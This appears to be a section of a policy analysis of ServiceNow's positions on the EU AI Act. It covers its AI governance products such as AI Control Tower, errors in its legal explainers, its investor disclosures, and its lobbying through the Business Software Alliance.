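On 13 November 2024, seven weeks after the Pact launched, ServiceNow (2024) announced several new controls for Now Assist. One of them, Now Assist Guardian, monitors for offensive content, security weaknesses and leaks of sensitive information. Customers could also build test datasets to measure an AI feature's accuracy, and see how much their staff used Now Assist and whether it was worth the money. The broader governance package went to a limited set of customers first, with general release expected in early 2025. ServiceNow did not mention the AI Act in the announcement. It referred to AI regulation only in the standard warning to investors at the end, as something that could disrupt the company's plans.

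In that announcement, "AI control tower" described what a shared inventory of AI systems would make possible. In May 2025 ServiceNow launched a product with that name. According to ServiceNow, customers can use its platform to govern AI they have built themselves, other developers' models, AI agents, and AI features in software they rent. Managers oversee all of this in AI Control Tower.

The software first looks for AI systems across the organisation and records them in one inventory. *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* (Gillin, 2026) reports that the additions of October 2026 included more than 400 connectors to other vendors' systems and detection of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without approval. Customers can assess the risk of each system with ServiceNow's questionnaire on the Act's risk classes.

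The October additions also let customers limit what agents do. A feature called AI Passport gives each agent a signed digital credential that lists what it may do, which systems it may use and who is accountable for it. In ServiceNow's demonstration, a customer service agent was allowed to pay refunds below $25. It paid an $18 refund by itself, but the software blocked a $40 one because a person had to review it. Customers can also pause an agent, restrict it or switch it off. These controls do much more than keep records, and they could produce useful evidence for an audit. But the demonstration used a simple dollar limit, and it would be much harder to write a rule that stops an agent from refusing leave unfairly.

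The software also leaves much of the legal work to the customer:

| Task | What the software can do | What the customer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Find AI systems, including unapproved ones, and list them | Find out what staff really use each system for |
| Risk assessment | Ask the questions and store the answers | Answer correctly and take responsibility for the result |
| Monitoring | Track agents, block actions above a limit and suspend an agent | Choose sensible limits and give someone the authority to step in |

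Some duties under the Act require a company to decide or act itself. The provider of a high-risk system must have the system assessed against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it meets them. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Software can issue reminders and store the proof, but a company that fails in one of these duties is liable even if its software showed that it had complied.

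ServiceNow therefore went too far in its 2025 explainer when it told businesses that AI Control Tower enables them to "stay compliant with the EU AI Act". The consultancy Protiviti was more careful in *Effectively Implementing the EU AI Act* (2025), which presents four uses of the ServiceNow platform, from building an inventory to automated monitoring, as ways to support compliance.

### Explaining the law

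The explainer, which dates from mid-2025, gets the main structure of the Act right, including the four risk levels and the maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of global turnover. It is less reliable on banned practices. As examples, ServiceNow gives technologies for predictive policing, live facial recognition and collecting biometric data from social media. Article 5 does contain a ban related to each, but the bans differ from these descriptions:

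- **Predictive policing:** Article 5 bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.
- **Live facial recognition:** The ban covers its use for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. It has exceptions, for example for finding abduction victims or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.
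- **Biometric data:** The ban concerns the untargeted collection of facial images to build facial recognition databases. It covers fewer kinds of data than ServiceNow's wording suggests but more sources, since it includes the whole internet and CCTV footage.

Simplifications are normal in a short explainer, and these would mostly make a company that relied on them too cautious. More importantly, ServiceNow does not mention the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons. A call centre that used AI to detect anger in its employees' voices would break this ban. For companies that buy software for customer service and HR, it is far more relevant than the rules on policing.

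Adam Spearing, a ServiceNow vice president who works on selling AI in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, wrote in an undated guest post for Irish Tech News that Article 72 of the Act was "coming into force" and creating new rules on monitoring high-risk AI. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after it is sold.

Spearing's description was reasonable if it was written before the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. It is less clear whether the delay also covers Article 72. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the Commission's original proposal delayed Chapter III of the Act, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. If the final amendment has the same scope, Article 72 formally took effect in August 2026. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the test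 for whether a system is high-risk is in Chapter III, so in practice the monitoring duty for Annex III systems probably does not start until December 2027.

Spearing also presented Article 72 as a change for organisations across Europe, although the duty falls on providers. Most companies that buy AI are deployers, which have a lighter duty to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and report problems. Spearing's practical advice is sounder. It includes giving one person or team responsibility for AI governance and ruling out AI for processes where the risk is too high. Neither step depends on when Article 72 applies.

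### Its own compliance

ServiceNow was most direct about its own position when it addressed investors. In its *Annual Report 2024*, published in early 2025, the company said the AI Act places new requirements on AI providers that "will need to be addressed" by various deadlines. It warned that AI laws could force it to change how it handles data, which could be expensive, and could make it harder for customers to adopt or keep using its products. The report also treats AI governance as a source of sales. In it, the chief executive, Bill McDermott, told shareholders that ServiceNow was "uniquely qualified" to help businesses govern AI agents.

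Companies listed in the United States must disclose significant risks and tend to list many, so the warning does not mean that ServiceNow expects the Act to harm it. The company did not estimate the cost of compliance or name the products the law would affect most.

ServiceNow's later statements are more confident but narrower. Its 2025 Code of Practice announcement concerns general-purpose models, and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the company's management system. ServiceNow does not appear to have claimed in public that it complies with the Act as a whole, which is reasonable because most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

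### Positions on the law

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, announced in May 2019 that ServiceNow had become a member and that Elmer, its general counsel, would join the board (BSA (2019)). In its 2025 explainer, ServiceNow said it was working with BSA to "help guide EU decision-making" on the rules that supplement the Act. It did not say what it was asking for, so BSA's published positions are the best available guide, though individual members may disagree with parts of them.

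BSA, ServiceNow's trade association, wanted a lighter Act and more time to comply. In January 2026, BSA (2026) welcomed the Commission's plan to simplify the Act, including more flexible monitoring of AI systems after sale, which Article 72 covers. BSA was therefore trying to soften the same duty that Spearing used to show how much pressure companies were under. In April, BSA asked for clear deadlines and opposed new obligations along the AI value chain, the series of companies that develop, adapt and supply an AI system. These could easily affect ServiceNow, which builds on other developers' models and sells software that its customers then adapt.

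The final deal disappointed BSA. In *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026), its policy director for the region, Hadrien Valembois, counted only two true simplifications: the delay for high-risk systems and an exemption for sectors under the EU's machinery rules. After the delay took effect, BSA asked its members for comments. Workday supported the new date because companies need finished standards to demonstrate compliance, but said they should keep preparing. BSA's *Happy Anniversary* (2026) quotes four companies, but not ServiceNow.

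ServiceNow's own lobbying is harder to follow. Its German subsidiary has been in the German parliament's lobbying register since March 2022. According to Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it spent between €170,001 and €180,000 on lobbying in 2025 and had the equivalent of one full-time employee doing it. The company states that its activities only support sales, by explaining what its software can do for public administration, and do not aim to influence legislation. It lists no legislative projects. The 2025 version of the entry has the same wording and gives the same spending range for 2024. By contrast, Salesforce told the register in June 2024 that it was lobbying on the AI Act and supported a risk-based approach (Lobbyregister, 2025).

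The German register covers lobbying of the German parliament and government, so the entry does not conflict with ServiceNow's work on EU rules through BSA. Direct lobbying of the EU institutions would belong in the EU's public Transparency Register.

ServiceNow has also planned to do more policy work itself. An undated job advertisement, *Director, Global Government Affairs and Public Policy*, describes a new post for Europe, with Germany among the priority countries. The director would "monitor and influence EU-level initiatives", advise on AI governance and help align regulatory developments with the company's sales strategy. The advertisement does not show whether anyone has done this work.

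ServiceNow's fullest public statement of its own views is *For Europe to Benefit From Its AI Investments*, a June 2026 op-ed by Combiz Abdolrahimi, its head of government affairs. Abdolrahimi argues that Europe has rules for AI but lacks the tools to apply them inside organisations, and calls for a "governance layer" that lets companies and governments trace an AI decision to its source and correct it before it does harm. Abdolrahimi also wants public bodies to buy AI only from vendors that provide audit trails and whose products work with other systems, and wants regulators to reward good governance and avoid "burdensome and unnecessary regulatory barriers". The op-ed does not name the AI Act or take a position on the delay, which the EU was then about to adopt.

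Its evidence is weak. Abdolrahimi cites an IBM survey in which chief executives said only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return, and says more than 80% of French organisations report no measurable financial impact from AI. These figures may show that many AI projects disappoint, but they don't show that poor governance is the reason, since a chatbot with an excellent audit trail could still fail because nobody wants to use it.

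### What ServiceNow stands to gain

Much of the work under the AI Act consists of keeping inventories, assigning responsibility, recording decisions and getting approvals, and ServiceNow has built software for this kind of work for years. It also uses AI on its own employees, so it knows some of the problems deployers face. Because it builds logging tools, lawmakers have good reason to ask it whether a logging requirement is practical.

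ServiceNow also earns money when companies worry about compliance. When it reported its 2025 results, it told investors it was building "the AI control tower for business reinvention". Its partners use the law to attract customers too. In *Bridging compliance and autonomy*, a webinar made with ServiceNow, the IT services company DXC promises to explain how ServiceNow's software helps organisations meet the Act's requirements. Abdolrahimi wrote that "every responsible organization needs an AI Control Tower". He defined the term as a general ability and did not say that it is also the name of a ServiceNow product.

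The procurement proposals would also help the company. Requiring audit trails would favour vendors that already provide them. Requiring products to work together would make it harder for competitors to stop ServiceNow's software from connecting to theirs, a risk the company described in its 2024 annual report. Both proposals are still sensible, because audit trails help public bodies investigate mistakes and compatible products make it easier to change supplier, including from ServiceNow.

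However, strict regulation also has drawbacks for ServiceNow. The company has to comply with the Act itself, and it told investors that AI laws might slow sales. Its trade association also supported a delay, which gives customers less reason to buy compliance tools quickly. ServiceNow would probably benefit most from rules that require good records without discouraging companies from using AI, which is close to what Abdolrahimi recommends.

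This interest matters less where outsiders can check what ServiceNow says. Anyone can compare its account of the law with the Act, and its lobbying entry and BSA's positions are public. Its statements about its own documentation and safety evaluations are harder to check without seeing the documents. No one can yet confirm that AI Control Tower keeps a customer compliant with the high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply yet. But a customer can already test the inventory by leaving a few of its AI systems off the list it gives ServiceNow and seeing how many the software finds.
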